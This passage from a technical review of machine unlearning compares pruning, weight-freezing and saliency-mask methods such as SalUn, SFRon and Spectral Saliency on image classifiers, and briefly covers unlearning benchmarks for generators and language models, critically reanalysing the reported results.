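| Influence unlearning | 87.8% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 97.2% | 91.4% | 90.8% |

Every method forgot more of the class in the sparse network. Fine-tuning improved most and lost no accuracy on the retained data, although the network still classified about a quarter of the forgotten images correctly. Gradient ascent already forgot most of the class in the dense network, and pruning lowered its retain accuracy by about five points and its test accuracy by about four. Its average gap to the retrained model still fell, from 7.1 to 6.4 points, because its gains on the two measures of forgetting were larger than these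 losses.

The retrained model also lost three points of test accuracy, so unlearning in a sparse network is measured against a less accurate model than unlearning in a dense one. The fine-tuned sparse network was 2.5 points more accurate on test images than the sparse retrained model. This counts as a larger gap, even though the fine-tuned network's own accuracy had not changed.

Pruning helped less with random forgetting. When the forget set was a random 10% of CIFAR-10, the average gap fell by 0.6 to 1.2 points, depending on the method, and influence unlearning lost more than three points of retain accuracy. On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning a sparse network raised the error on the forgotten images from 0.8% to only 8.4%, compared with 27.6% for the sparse retrained model. The fine-tuned network therefore probably kept most of what it had memorised about those images.

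Jia and colleagues also ran a membership inference attack on the retained images and found that it succeeded less often as sparsity increased. They present this as a privacy gain with no drawback. The result also suggests that pruning weakens the network's memory of its training data in general, not of the forget set in particular.

### Why a better pruning method unlearned worse

Iterative magnitude pruning alternates between training and removing small weights, and often finds the most accurate sparse networks. It did so in Jia and colleagues' experiments too, but when fine-tuned to unlearn, these networks forgot less than networks pruned in one step, and they forgot even less as sparsity increased. Their explanation is that each round of training uses the forget set, so the mask (the choice of which weights survive) increasingly reflects it, and unlearning does not change the mask.

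One-shot pruning also uses weights trained on the forget set, but only once. SynFlow prunes the network before training and uses no data, so it avoids this dependence on the forget set completely. SynFlow improved forgetting compared with a dense network, but one-shot pruning generally came closer to the retrained model, so dependence on the forget set is not the only thing that matters. Running iterative pruning on the retain set alone would test the explanation directly.

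### A penalty that favours small weights

Jia and colleagues also developed a version that needs no separate pruning step. It fine-tunes the network on the retain set while adding a penalty on the absolute size of every weight:

$$L_r(w)+\gamma\sum_i|w_i|$$

Under the quadratic approximation, the penalty moves the best value of a weight with Fisher score $F_i$ on the retain set towards zero by $\gamma/F_i$, or all the way to zero if the weight's magnitude is smaller than that. With $\gamma=0.01$, a weight of 0.5 shrinks to 0.25 if its score is 0.04, but only to 0.4975 if its score is 4. Like FedMemPrune, the penalty therefore acts mainly on weights that matter little for the retained data, whether or not they matter for the forget set.

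The penalty also shrinks weights that the network still needs, so its timing matters. Jia and colleagues compared three penalty schedules on the task of forgetting a random 10% of CIFAR-10.

| Method | Forget error | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 5.4% | 100% | 94.4% |
| Fine-tuning without a penalty | 6.8% | 96.6% | 90.1% |
| Constant penalty | 6.6% | 96.5% | 87.3% |
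| Growing penalty | 3.8% | 97.1% | 90.6% |
| Shrinking penalty | 5.4% | 97.4% | 91.3% |

The shrinking penalty gave the best results on all three measures, probably because the last passes through the data could repair some of the early damage. It took 2.5 minutes, while retraining took 42. But the network's test accuracy was about three points lower than the retrained model's, and the penalty also lost accuracy in later comparisons with methods that freeze most weights.

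Jia and colleagues also tested whether the network's features remained useful for new tasks. They removed 300 classes from a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and then trained only a new final layer to recognise pet breeds. Accuracy was 86.3% both with the penalty and with retraining.

### When the mask itself depends on the deleted data

If the forget set influences which weights survive pruning, unlearning the values of those weights is not enough. In *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore propose using a model retrained on the retain set and then pruned again as a stricter standard. They iteratively pruned a ResNet-18 to 60% sparsity, once with all the data and once without 5% of it. Only about 58% of the pruned weights were the same in both cases.

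How surprising this is depends on how they calculated the overlap. Two random masks that each remove 60% of the weights would share 60% of their pruned weights, so masks with a 58% overlap could be no more alike than chance. If the figure is instead the number of weights pruned in both networks divided by the number pruned in either, chance would give 43%. Either way, deleting a small part of the data coincided with a large change in the mask. However, small random differences can grow over the many rounds of training in iterative pruning. Without a comparison of repeated runs on identical data, it is unclear how much of the change came from the deletion.

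The "un-pruning" algorithm of Xiao and colleagues updates the mask without retraining:

1. Give the pruned weights non-zero values again, either new random values or the ones they had before training. Most unlearning methods would otherwise leave them at zero.
2. Run any unlearning method on the full network.
3. Return a small share of weights, those that are now largest, to the mask, and set the other pruned weights back to zero.
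4. Repeat these steps several times, then remove the smallest weights until the network is back at its original sparsity.

Restoring the original starting values worked better than using random ones. At 60% sparsity, un-pruning took between 48 and 1,778 seconds, depending on the unlearning method, while retraining and pruning again took 12,217 seconds.

The error bound for un-pruning closely follows the one by Jia and colleagues. It grows with the square of the learning rate, the number of steps, the size of the remaining weights and the largest curvature. It limits the error in the weights, but not the number of wrong positions in the mask. Other things being equal, the bound should shrink as sparsity rises, because fewer weights remain. Xiao and colleagues cite as support a measured divergence from the repruned model, but that divergence generally grows with sparsity.

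In the same measurements, the reduction in divergence depended heavily on the unlearning method. At 95% sparsity, un-pruning reduced the divergence from 21.8 to 15.1 with a Fisher-based method and to 19.1 with one designed for certified unlearning. The four other methods reduced it by 0.25 or less, and one of them had no measurable effect at any sparsity.

Xiao and colleagues also compared the final masks with those of repruned models after deleting 20% of the data. They divided the number of weights that both models kept by the number that either kept.

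| Network | Sparsity | Overlap | Overlap expected by chance | Test accuracy: un-pruned | Retrained and repruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 19% | 84.2% | 68% | 57.4% | 56.6% |
| Vision transformer | 41% | 45.8% | 42% | 70.3% | 72.7% |

The transformer's mask was barely closer to the repruned one than a random mask would have been. For ResNet-18, the overlap was well above chance, but it may already have been high before un-pruning. When the researchers tried to reconstruct training images from a sparse network, the distance between the reconstructions and the real images was 9% to 10% larger after un-pruning. They did not report variation between repeated runs for any of these results.

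### A membership test that can give any answer

Xiao and colleagues had planned to judge forgetting by membership inference, in which a classifier learns to distinguish retained images from test images and then labels the forgotten ones. But they found that changing the ratio of retained to test images in the classifier's training data by a few per cent, while keeping it close to one to one, could move the share of forgotten images labelled as training data anywhere between 0 and 1. In some versions of the attack, the share jumped from one extreme to the other.

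Jia and colleagues used an attack of this type, so their membership scores are weaker evidence than their accuracy figures. The problem is most serious for attacks that classify each image with a fixed cut-off. If an unlearned network gives nearly the same confidence to all images, a tiny shift in the cut-off can change how every image is classified. Scores that rank forgotten images against unseen ones do not use a cut-off, so this result does not discredit them.

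### Removing the channels of a class

The pruning methods described so far remove individual weights from anywhere in the network. Structured pruning removes whole units, such as the channels of a convolutional network, each of which detects a particular visual pattern. This makes the network smaller and faster on ordinary hardware. It could also remove a class directly if some channels were used only for that class.

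In *Federated Unlearning via Class-Discriminative Pruning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021) pruned networks trained by federated learning, where the server never sees the participants' images. Each participant reports each channel's average response to each class. The server then scores the channels with a formula that search engines use to find words typical of a document. A channel's score for a class is its share of the total response to that class, multiplied by a factor that is larger the fewer classes the channel responds to strongly. With ten classes, this factor is $\log(11/2)=1.7$ if the channel's response is above average for only one class, and zero if it is above average for all ten. In each layer, the server removes the 5% to 15% of channels, depending on the network, that score highest for the class to be forgotten. The participants then fine-tune the network on the other classes.

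| Network and data | Accuracy on remaining classes: original | After pruning | After fine-tuning | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 83.3% | 20.8% | 86.4% | 86.3% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 84.0% | 11.1% | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 84.4% | 17.8% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 52.9% | 1.3% | 59.6% | 59.3% |

Accuracy on the forgotten class fell to zero in every case. Accuracy on the other classes also fell to near chance, and the figure of 11.1% is exactly what guessing among nine classes gives. The collapse on CIFAR-100 suggests that the other classes depended on the pruned channels too. Wang and colleagues take it as a sign that they had cut the channels most relevant to the forgotten class, but it is weaker evidence for that. Fine-tuning repaired the damage in roughly an eighth to an eleventh as many rounds as retraining took. The repaired network's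 accuracy on each CIFAR-10 class differed from the retrained network's by less than 0.6 points. The method works only for whole classes, because the server never sees individual images and so cannot assess their contribution.

*ModHiFi* removes a class with neither the original data nor any fine-tuning. Kashyap, Murti and colleagues (2025), who developed it, use synthetic images of the class instead. A channel's output is a sum of contributions from the channels in the layer below. For each contribution $A$ to an output $Y$, they calculate how much of the output it could reproduce alone, with the best scaling factor $\alpha$:

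$$1-\frac{\mathbb E\lVert Y-\alpha A\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\lVert Y\rVert^2}$$

They then set the connections with the highest scores to zero. In transformers they reverse the sign of the weights instead. No step requires gradients. Averaged over the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the results depended heavily on the network:

| Network | Original accuracy | Forget accuracy | Accuracy on remaining classes |
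|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.0% | 0.2% | 93.0% |
| VGG-19 | 93.5% | 0.9% | 77.9% |
| Swin transformer | 92.3% | 8.8% | 73.6% |

ResNet-50 lost only two points, and the procedure took ten seconds. The other two networks lost 16 and 19 points. A likely reason is that the score uses only images of the class to be forgotten, so it also selects connections that all classes need. Ten passes of fine-tuning on real training data brought the transformer's accuracy on the remaining classes to 91.1%, but the same fine-tuning on synthetic images brought it only to 84.6%.

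Comparing importance on the forget and retain sets should avoid some of this damage. *PruneForget* (Tai, Zheng and Yeh, 2026) divides the size of each channel group's gradient on the forget set by its size on the retain set, much as SSD does for single weights. Groups with a high ratio receive a stronger penalty and are more likely to be pruned. The method unlearns both before and after pruning. The paper reports a negligible gap between the resulting model and one that was retrained and then pruned.

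The baselines show that adding an unlearning step after pruning can easily overshoot. After forgetting a random 10% of CIFAR-10, the retrained and pruned model, which is the standard for comparison, misclassified 6.0% of the forgotten images. A network that was pruned and then treated with SFRon, a gradient-based unlearning method, misclassified 20.9% of them, and its test accuracy was 3.4 points below the standard. Pruning without a separate unlearning step gave 5.2%, and test accuracy differed from the standard by 0.4 points.

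### Which retained images a pruned network loses

Average accuracy does not show whether pruning harms all retained data equally. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each of several sparsities, removing small weights gradually during training. On ImageNet, they counted the classes whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than the average, and the test images whose most common prediction across the 30 networks changed with pruning.

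| Sparsity | Test accuracy | Classes affected, out of 1,000 | Images affected, out of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |

At the significance level used, about 50 classes would appear affected by chance, so the result at 30% sparsity means little. At 70% sparsity, more than a third of the classes had changed significantly, although average accuracy had fallen by less than two points. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the losses were larger and more concentrated. Even dense networks classified only 40% of the affected images correctly. Human reviewers judged the label wrong or inadequate for 20% of these images, compared with 9% of other images. They also had to choose between closely related classes more often when reviewing the affected images.

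Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, explain the pattern with the same kind of approximation that describes unlearning. If pruning changes the weights by $d$, the loss of a group $a$ rises by at most about

$$\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert+\tfrac12\lambda_a\lVert d\rVert^2$$

where $g_a$ is the gradient of the group's average loss and $\lambda_a$ is its largest curvature. At the end of training, the gradients of all examples cancel, but those of a single group need not. With one group of 900 examples and another of 100, the smaller group's average gradient is nine times as large. The curvature term is larger for groups that the network classifies with less certainty. In a test with photographs of faces, accuracy on the largest ethnic group, 42% of the data, held steady or rose as pruning increased. Accuracy on the smallest, 7% of the data,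 was lower to begin with and fell sharply.

In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for rare diseases when they tested four pruning methods on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. With all four methods, performance generally fell earlier and further on rarer conditions than on more common ones. In the X-ray data, the most common label had 44,625 training images and the rarest had 88.

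Some of this damage is avoidable. In small networks that detect attacks on connected devices, *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) attributes most of it to pruning every layer by the same rule. Changes in the accuracy of single classes are also easy to blame wrongly on pruning. In a vision transformer that *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) examines, fine-tuning without pruning changed the accuracy of individual classes about as much as removing 70% of the weights did (standard deviations of 5.3 and 5.7 points).

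Most of these unlearning experiments use CIFAR-10, which is poorly suited to detecting uneven damage from pruning. Hooker and colleagues found that pruning to 90% sparsity affected only two of its ten classes and 2% of its images, compared with 10% of images in ImageNet. Pruning is most likely to affect unusual images, which a network often has to memorise. Forgetting these images is desirable if they belong to the forget set, but magnitude pruning does not distinguish them from unusual images in the retain set.

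## Experiments that freeze most weights and update the rest

Freezing keeps some of a trained network's weights fixed while further training updates the rest. It acts like an infinite penalty on changing the frozen weights. Some methods freeze whole layers, while others use a mask to select individual weights to freeze.

### Retraining only the last layers

*Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2022) proposed two baselines that freeze the early layers of an image network, because those layers mostly detect general features and need the most computation. EU-k retrains the last $k$ layers from scratch on the retain set. CF-k continues training those layers on the retain set, in the hope that the network will forget the excluded data.

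Goel and colleagues removed one class from a five-class subset of CIFAR-10. The table shows how often each network still classified images of that class correctly. The accuracy on the other four classes follows from the reported test error, assuming each class makes up a fifth of the test images.

| Model | Removed training images still recognised | Test images of the class still recognised | Accuracy on the other classes | Seconds |
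|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% | 97.3% | 80% | – |
| CF-k, last layer | 18.3% | 12.3% | 83% | 4.4 |
| EU-k, last layer | 9.6% | 4.3% | 84% | 9.4 |
| CF-k, last 10 layers | 15.6% | 9.3% | 86% | 5.2 |
| EU-k, last 10 layers | 2.0% | 0% | 84% | 10.8 |
| Retrained | 0% | 0% | 84% | 12.3 |

Freezing the early layers did little or no harm to the other classes. Resetting the last ten layers saved only 12% of the retraining time, while CF-k saved more than half but forgot less. Goel and colleagues also ran Fisher forgetting on a network trained with its original procedure. Fisher forgetting took 14 times as long as retraining and raised the test error from 26.7% to 33.2%, yet the network still recognised 94.6% of the removed images.

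### What remains in frozen early layers

Golatkar and colleagues' shallow baseline, which changed only the final layer, failed the relearning test. Goel and colleagues designed a test that needs no relearning to detect what remains in the early layers. They swapped the labels of some images between two similar classes, such as cats and dogs, trained a network on the result, and used the mislabelled images as the forget set. A network retrained without those images learns to separate cats from dogs, so any extra confusion between the two classes after unlearning must come from the forget set.

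On a 110-layer network, retraining only the last layer removed a small part of the confusion between cats and dogs, and retraining more layers removed more. The network also confused test images, so it had not merely memorised the wrong labels. Its early layers had probably learned features that separate cats from dogs poorly, and a new final layer can only use the features it receives. Retraining more layers barely changed overall accuracy, so accuracy did not reveal the remaining confusion. In the ordinary test of removing a whole class, retraining the last layer matched full retraining.

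The original training also affects how many layers need retraining. Goel and colleagues trained some networks with early stopping and CutMix, which pastes patches of one image into another, to reduce memorisation. Retraining 10 layers of such a network removed nearly as much confusion as retraining 50 layers of an ordinary one.

### Updating part of every layer

In *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models Through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning*, Gogineni and Nadimi (2025) change a share of the weights in each layer instead of freezing whole layers. They apply this to three existing methods. Amnesiac unlearning stores the weight changes from every training batch and later subtracts the changes made by batches that contained forgotten images. Of the other two, one trains on random labels and the other raises the loss on the forget set.

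The table gives accuracy on the remaining classes after removing one class. Accuracy on the removed class is below 1% in every case. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and OrganAMNIST contains medical scans of organs.

| Network and data | Retrained | Amnesiac: full | Partial | Random labels: full | Partial | Raised loss: full | Partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 73.6% | 13.6% | 73.7% | 69.3% | 70.9% | 66.5% | 71.0% |
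| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 77.2% | 16.8% | 75.5% | 57.1% | 66.3% | 65.6% | 72.7% |
| VGG-19, SVHN | 93.7% | 22.3% | 90.1% | 80.6% | 89.3% | 84.9% | 89.8% |
| ResNet-50, OrganAMNIST | 92.8% | 18.0% | 89.9% | 91.9% | 94.2% | 60.9% | 71.7% |

Partial updates helped amnesiac unlearning most. Every batch mixes forgotten and retained images, so subtracting all the stored weight changes also removes much of what the network learned from the retained ones. Gogineni and Nadimi subtracted as little as they could while still bringing accuracy on the forgotten class to zero. Zero accuracy is a reasonable stopping point when class forgetting is judged by outputs, but, as the label-swapping test showed, it does not establish what the unchanged weights still contain.

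With random labels or a raised loss, the selected positions shift after each pass, so a weight frozen in one pass may change in the next. For random labels, Gogineni and Nadimi recommend changing more of the early layers, because wrong labels do little harm to general features. They recommend changing less of the early layers when the loss is raised, to protect those features. Both patterns improved retained accuracy, but the study did not test either method with the opposite pattern, so it does not show that the direction matters.

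### SalUn: a mask based on the forget gradient

The best-known method that chooses individual weights is SalUn, short for saliency unlearning, which Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *SalUn*. It computes the gradient of the average loss on the forget set at the trained weights and compares its size with a threshold $\gamma$:

$$m_i=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }\left|\partial L_f/\partial w_i\right|\ge\gamma\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

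Weights with $m_i=0$ stay frozen. Fan and colleagues usually set the threshold at the median, which leaves half the weights trainable. They then give each image to be forgotten a random wrong label and train those weights on the relabelled images, adding a second loss term for correctly labelled retained images.

The table applies this rule to four weights with invented values. For comparison, it shows the ratio of Fisher scores, which SSD uses in a similar form, and $g_i^2/F_i$. According to the quadratic theory, $g_i^2/F_i$ is proportional to the benefit of unfreezing a weight under a Fisher penalty.

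| Weight | Forget gradient $g_i$ | SalUn | Fisher score, forget set | Fisher score, retain set $F_i$ | Ratio of scores | $g_i^2/F_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | free | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| B | −0.50 | free | 0.5 | 0.01 | 50 | 25 |
| C | 0.10 | frozen | 0.4 | 0.02 | 20 | 0.5 |
| D | −0.02 | frozen | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.04 |

The gradient sizes are 0.80, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.02, so the median is 0.30 and SalUn updates A and B. The other two measures would both select B and C. SalUn updates A because its mask ignores the retain set, even though changing A raises the retain loss 400 times as much as changing B by the same amount. Only the retained images used in later training can limit that damage. SalUn freezes C because the gradients of different forgotten images nearly cancel when averaged, which cannot happen in the Fisher score.

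Fan and colleagues compared SalUn with random labelling without a mask on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, averaging over ten runs.

| Model | Forget 10%: forget accuracy | Retain | Test | Forget 50%: forget accuracy | Retain | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 94.8% | 100% | 94.3% | 92.1% | 100% | 91.7% |
| Random labels | 92.4% | 99.7% | 92.8% | 95.2% | 99.6% | 91.3% |
| SalUn | 97.2% | 99.6% | 93.9% | 92.3% | 94.3% | 89.3% |

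With 10% of the data removed, SalUn's test accuracy was a point higher than random labelling's. Random labelling forgot too much and SalUn too little, each missing the retrained model's forget accuracy by 2.4 points. With 50% removed, SalUn nearly matched the retrained model's forget accuracy, but its retain accuracy was more than five points lower than random labelling's. The mask may not explain all these differences, because Fan and colleagues describe plain random labelling as training on the forget set alone.

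When 10% of the training images were to be forgotten, SalUn reduced the average gap to the retrained model from 7.2 points with random labelling to 1.2. Almost all of this improvement came from one of the four measures, the share of forgotten images that a membership attack labels as unseen. That share was 12.9% for the retrained model, 37.4% after random labelling and 14.4% after SalUn. Fan and colleagues follow the evaluation by Jia and colleagues, which relies on the same unstable type of attack.

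SalUn forgot too much on harder data. Tran and Le (2025), in *WSS-CL*, tested it on CIFAR-100 with 10% of the images removed. Its accuracy on the removed images was 59.7%, compared with 76.5% for the retrained model, and its test accuracy was five points too low.

### SFRon: using the retain set's curvature

*Unified Gradient-Based Machine Unlearning with Remain Geometry Enhancement* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SFRon, which aims to forget while changing the predictions on retained data as little as possible. A mask selects which weights to update for forgetting by comparing each weight's importance to the forget set with its importance to the retain set. The method then alternates between two loops. The fast inner loop raises the loss on the forget set using masked updates and fine-tunes on the retain set. The slow outer loop moves the stored weights part of the way towards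 the inner loop's result.

The quadratic approximation shows how fine-tuning brings in curvature without anyone computing a curvature matrix. Suppose that a forgetting step moves the weights by $d$ from the minimum of the retain loss. After $k$ steps of gradient descent on that loss with learning rate $\eta$, the remaining change is

$$(I-\eta F)^k d$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $F$ is the retain set's Fisher matrix, standing in for the curvature. With $\eta=0.1$ and five steps, a weight with a score of 4 keeps only 8% of its change, while one with a score of 0.04 keeps 98%. Fine-tuning therefore undoes the changes that harm the retained data most.

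It also accounts for interactions between weights, which a mask based on single weights cannot do. For the earlier pair of weights with scores of 1 and an off-diagonal entry of 0.9, 35% of the change remains after the five steps if the forgetting step raises both weights, but 95% remains if it raises one and lowers the other.

### Spectral Saliency: selecting directions instead of weights

Bai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning*, also take interactions into account, but by filtering the update itself. The weights of a layer form a matrix, and so does their gradient. At every training step, the method splits this gradient into simple patterns (its singular components), each with its own strength, and discards the weakest. A layer with four weights shows the difference from a mask:

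$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}=0.95\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+0.05\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

If Spectral Saliency keeps only the stronger pattern, all four weights receive an update of 0.95. A mask that frees half the weights would instead update the two with a gradient of 1 and freeze the others. Spectral Saliency therefore blocks certain combinations of changes without freezing any individual weight. For parameters that do not form a matrix, it uses a mask like SalUn's.

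The update uses the sum of the gradients of the forgetting objective and the retain loss. If both gradients are large for a weight but their sum is small, they must nearly cancel. For example, gradients of 0.50 and −0.45 sum to 0.05, and a small step along that sum improves forgetting but raises the retain loss. Bai and colleagues prove this for single weights and prove a similar result for singular components. They also present it as a justification for masks like SalUn's, but SalUn computes its mask from the forget gradient alone, which can be small without any conflict. The two objectives can also conflict when the sum is large, as with gradients of 1.0 and −0.3, which sum to 0.7.

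### The methods compared

Bai and colleagues added their filter to SalUn and compared the combination with other methods on ResNet-18. Each cell gives forget, retain and test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five seeds for CIFAR-10 and three for Tiny-ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10, random 10% | CIFAR-10, random 50% | Tiny-ImageNet, random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 94.6 / 100 / 94.3 | 91.1 / 100 / 90.7 | 59.4 / 100 / 59.9 |
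| SSD | 99.5 / 99.5 / 93.3 | 100 / 100 / 94.5 | 100 / 100 / 61.4 |
| Sparsity penalty | 94.8 / 97.2 / 90.8 | 98.8 / 99.3 / 92.5 | 100 / 100 / 60.4 |
| SFRon | 97.3 / 99.8 / 94.1 | 95.9 / 100 / 93.0 | 98.8 / 100 / 60.7 |
| SalUn | 97.0 / 99.3 / 93.2 | 96.0 / 97.4 / 91.3 | 74.1 / 99.8 / 53.3 |
| Spectral Saliency | 97.1 / 99.4 / 93.3 | 93.1 / 94.9 / 89.4 | 56.5 / 99.8 / 51.3 |

SSD forgot almost nothing, as expected for large random samples. Jia and colleagues' sparsity penalty, which favours small weights, reached the right forget accuracy in the first test but lost 3.5 points of test accuracy.

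Spectral Saliency had the smallest average gap to the retrained model in all three tests, at 1.1, 3.2 and 5.4 points, compared with 1.2, 3.9 and 7.4 for SalUn. These averages again include a membership attack. On the three accuracies alone, SFRon was closest on CIFAR-10, with average gaps of 1.0 point at 10% and 2.4 at 50%, compared with 1.4 and 2.8 for Spectral Saliency.

With half of CIFAR-10 removed, Spectral Saliency's accuracy was 3.0 points lower than SalUn's on the forgotten images, but also 2.5 points lower on the retained images, so part of the drop reflects general damage to the model. A model retrained without the forgotten images was 8.9 points more accurate on retained images than on forgotten ones. This difference was 4.1 points for SFRon, 1.8 for Spectral Saliency and 1.3 for SalUn.

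Forgetting was much more selective on Tiny-ImageNet. Spectral Saliency came within three points of the target forget accuracy and kept almost all its retain accuracy, but its test accuracy was 8.6 points below the retrained model's. SSD, the sparsity penalty and SFRon kept their test accuracy but forgot almost nothing. Retain accuracy alone would not have distinguished these outcomes.

Varying the share of components that Spectral Saliency keeps between 30% and 90% made little difference. On CIFAR-10 with 10% removed, average gaps across that range were 1.1 to 1.3 points, with standard deviations of about 0.2. Keeping only 10% of components gave a gap of 1.9 points. Bai and colleagues did not report the same training with all components kept, so the filter's own contribution is unclear.

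### Damage to similar retained images

Average retain accuracy can also hide damage to the retained images most like the forgotten ones. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) found that, with both random labels and gradient ascent, the closer retained examples were to the forgotten class, the more the unlearned model's predictions on them differed from the retrained model's.

Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, asked whether a better choice of weights reduces such damage. They removed a random 5,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images. For each removed image, they used the original network's internal features to find the most similar retained image of the same class. This gave 4,575 distinct retained images.

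One method scores each weight by its size multiplied by the size of its gradient. It resets the highest-scoring channels, up to 30% of all weights, and trains only those on the retain set. The experiments compared three importance scores: the forget-set score alone, the forget-set score minus the retain-set score, and the forget-set score divided by the retain-set score.

| Model | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Accuracy on similar retained images | Test accuracy |
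|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 86.3% | 100% | 100% | 85.9% |
| Forget set alone | 83.6% | 99.51% | 99.69% | 83.3% |
| Difference | 85.8% | 99.89% | 99.96% | 85.3% |
| Ratio | 90.2% | 99.99% | 99.98% | 87.1% |

Subtracting the retain score brought forget and test accuracy closer to the retrained model's. The evidence about similar images is weaker. The network misclassified about 14 of them when the method ignored the retain set and about two when it subtracted the retain score. The study used a single random seed. Even ignoring the retain set damaged these images less than retained images in general. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues suggest that they are typical images, which a network can easily relearn from the many others like them.

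Selecting channels by the ratio led to too little forgetting. The ratio can rank channels highly even when they matter little to either set, as long as the retain score is close to zero. Resetting such channels does no harm but removes little. The ratio also gives a low rank to channels that matter to both sets, even though they may contain much of what the network should forget.

Accuracy on individual classes needs to be compared with the retrained model as well as the original network. With the difference score, accuracy on cats fell by 9.4 points from the original network, the largest fall of any class. But the retrained model was even less accurate on cats, so the fall does not indicate excessive damage.

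### Would a random mask do as well?

Freezing half the weights could help simply because it restrains training, whichever half is frozen. A random mask of the same size would test this. Fan and colleagues used one with an image generator. Among the classifier studies, Gogineni and Nadimi came closest, using amnesiac unlearning. They selected which stored weight changes to subtract at random within each layer, by size within each layer, or by size across the whole network. Random selection preserved the most accuracy on retained data.

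The comparison measured only retained accuracy, so it does not show that a random mask unlearns better. Selecting by size subtracts the largest changes, so it moves the network further than a random mask does. If the changes in a layer followed a bell curve, the largest 10% would account for 44% of their total squared size, compared with about 10% for a random 10%.

Tran and Le ran a related control, testing their method without a mask, with a hard mask like SalUn's, and with a soft mask that scales each weight's update according to the size of its gradient. The method pushes predictions on forgotten images towards equal probabilities and then separates the features of forgotten and retained images. For the four example weights, the soft mask would multiply the updates by 0.38, 0.24, 0.05 and 0.01. The table shows the average gap to the retrained model, in points, across measures that include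 a membership attack.

| Data removed at random | No mask | Hard mask | Soft mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 1.60 | 1.55 | 1.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 1.85 | 1.93 | 1.54 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 2.66 | 2.81 | 2.53 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 4.64 | 5.17 | 3.44 |

The hard mask did worse than no mask in three of the four tests. The soft mask did best in all four, but it also makes most updates much smaller, and Tran and Le did not test whether a lower learning rate would give the same results. They do not report how much results varied between runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

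A mask set at the median may restrict training less than it seems to. If the gradients followed a bell curve, the larger half would account for 93% of their total squared size, so the first step along the gradient would be almost as long as without a mask. A random half would account for 50%. A fair control would therefore tune the learning rate separately for each mask and compare retained accuracy at the same forget accuracy.

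## Experiments on image generators and language models

Researchers can retrain a CIFAR-10 classifier in under an hour and compare any unlearned classifier with the retrained one. They can rarely do this with large language models, because *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) describes full retraining of these models as generally infeasible.

The TOFU benchmark offers a partial substitute. Researchers fine-tune an existing language model on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. A second copy of the original model, fine-tuned only on the other authors, serves as the retrained model. Making this copy is feasible because only the fine-tuning has to be repeated. But TOFU tests the removal of recently added facts, which may take smaller changes than removing knowledge from the model's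 original training.

A language model's retain set is also only a small sample of what the model knows, whereas a classifier's covers everything the network should keep doing. One study described below uses a sample of Wikipedia articles to protect a model trained on the Pile, a huge and varied collection of text. Fisher scores from such a sample protect only the abilities that the sample exercises. A weight that matters only for arithmetic could get a low score if the articles contain no sums.

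The target of forgetting may be a concept instead of a list of examples. Ataee and Triantafillou adopt a distinction between "untraining", which removes the influence of particular examples, and "unlearning", which removes a concept or ability, such as hazardous knowledge of biology. When the target is a concept, even retraining may not define the right behaviour. An image generator trained without aeroplanes has no correct response to the label "aeroplane", so someone has to choose one.

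### A Fisher penalty and replayed images

Heng and Soh (2023), in *Selective Amnesia*, let the user choose what the generator should produce in place of the forgotten concept. Their method maximises

$$\mathbb E_{q(x|c_f)}\big[\log p_w(x|c_f)\big]-\lambda\sum_i\frac{F_i}{2}(w_i-w_i^{*})^2+\mathbb E_{p(x|c_r)}\big[\log p_w(x|c_r)\big]$$

The first term trains the generator to produce replacement images $q$ for the forgotten label $c_f$, which can be pure noise or pictures of something else. The second is the Fisher penalty from elastic weight consolidation. The third is replay, which continues training on images of the other concepts $c_r$ that the original model generated before unlearning. The method therefore needs no original training data, even to compute the Fisher scores.

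Training on replacement images avoids a problem with the approach Bayes' rule would suggest, which is to lower the likelihood of the forgotten images directly. The generators in this study provide only a lower bound on the likelihood, and lowering that bound does not necessarily lower the likelihood. When Heng and Soh tried the direct approach on a generator of handwritten digits, the model still generated the zeros it was meant to forget and generated the other digits less well. They prove that the best model for the replacement images cannot give the forgotten images a higher likelihood than the original model did, assuming that the original had learned the data perfectly.

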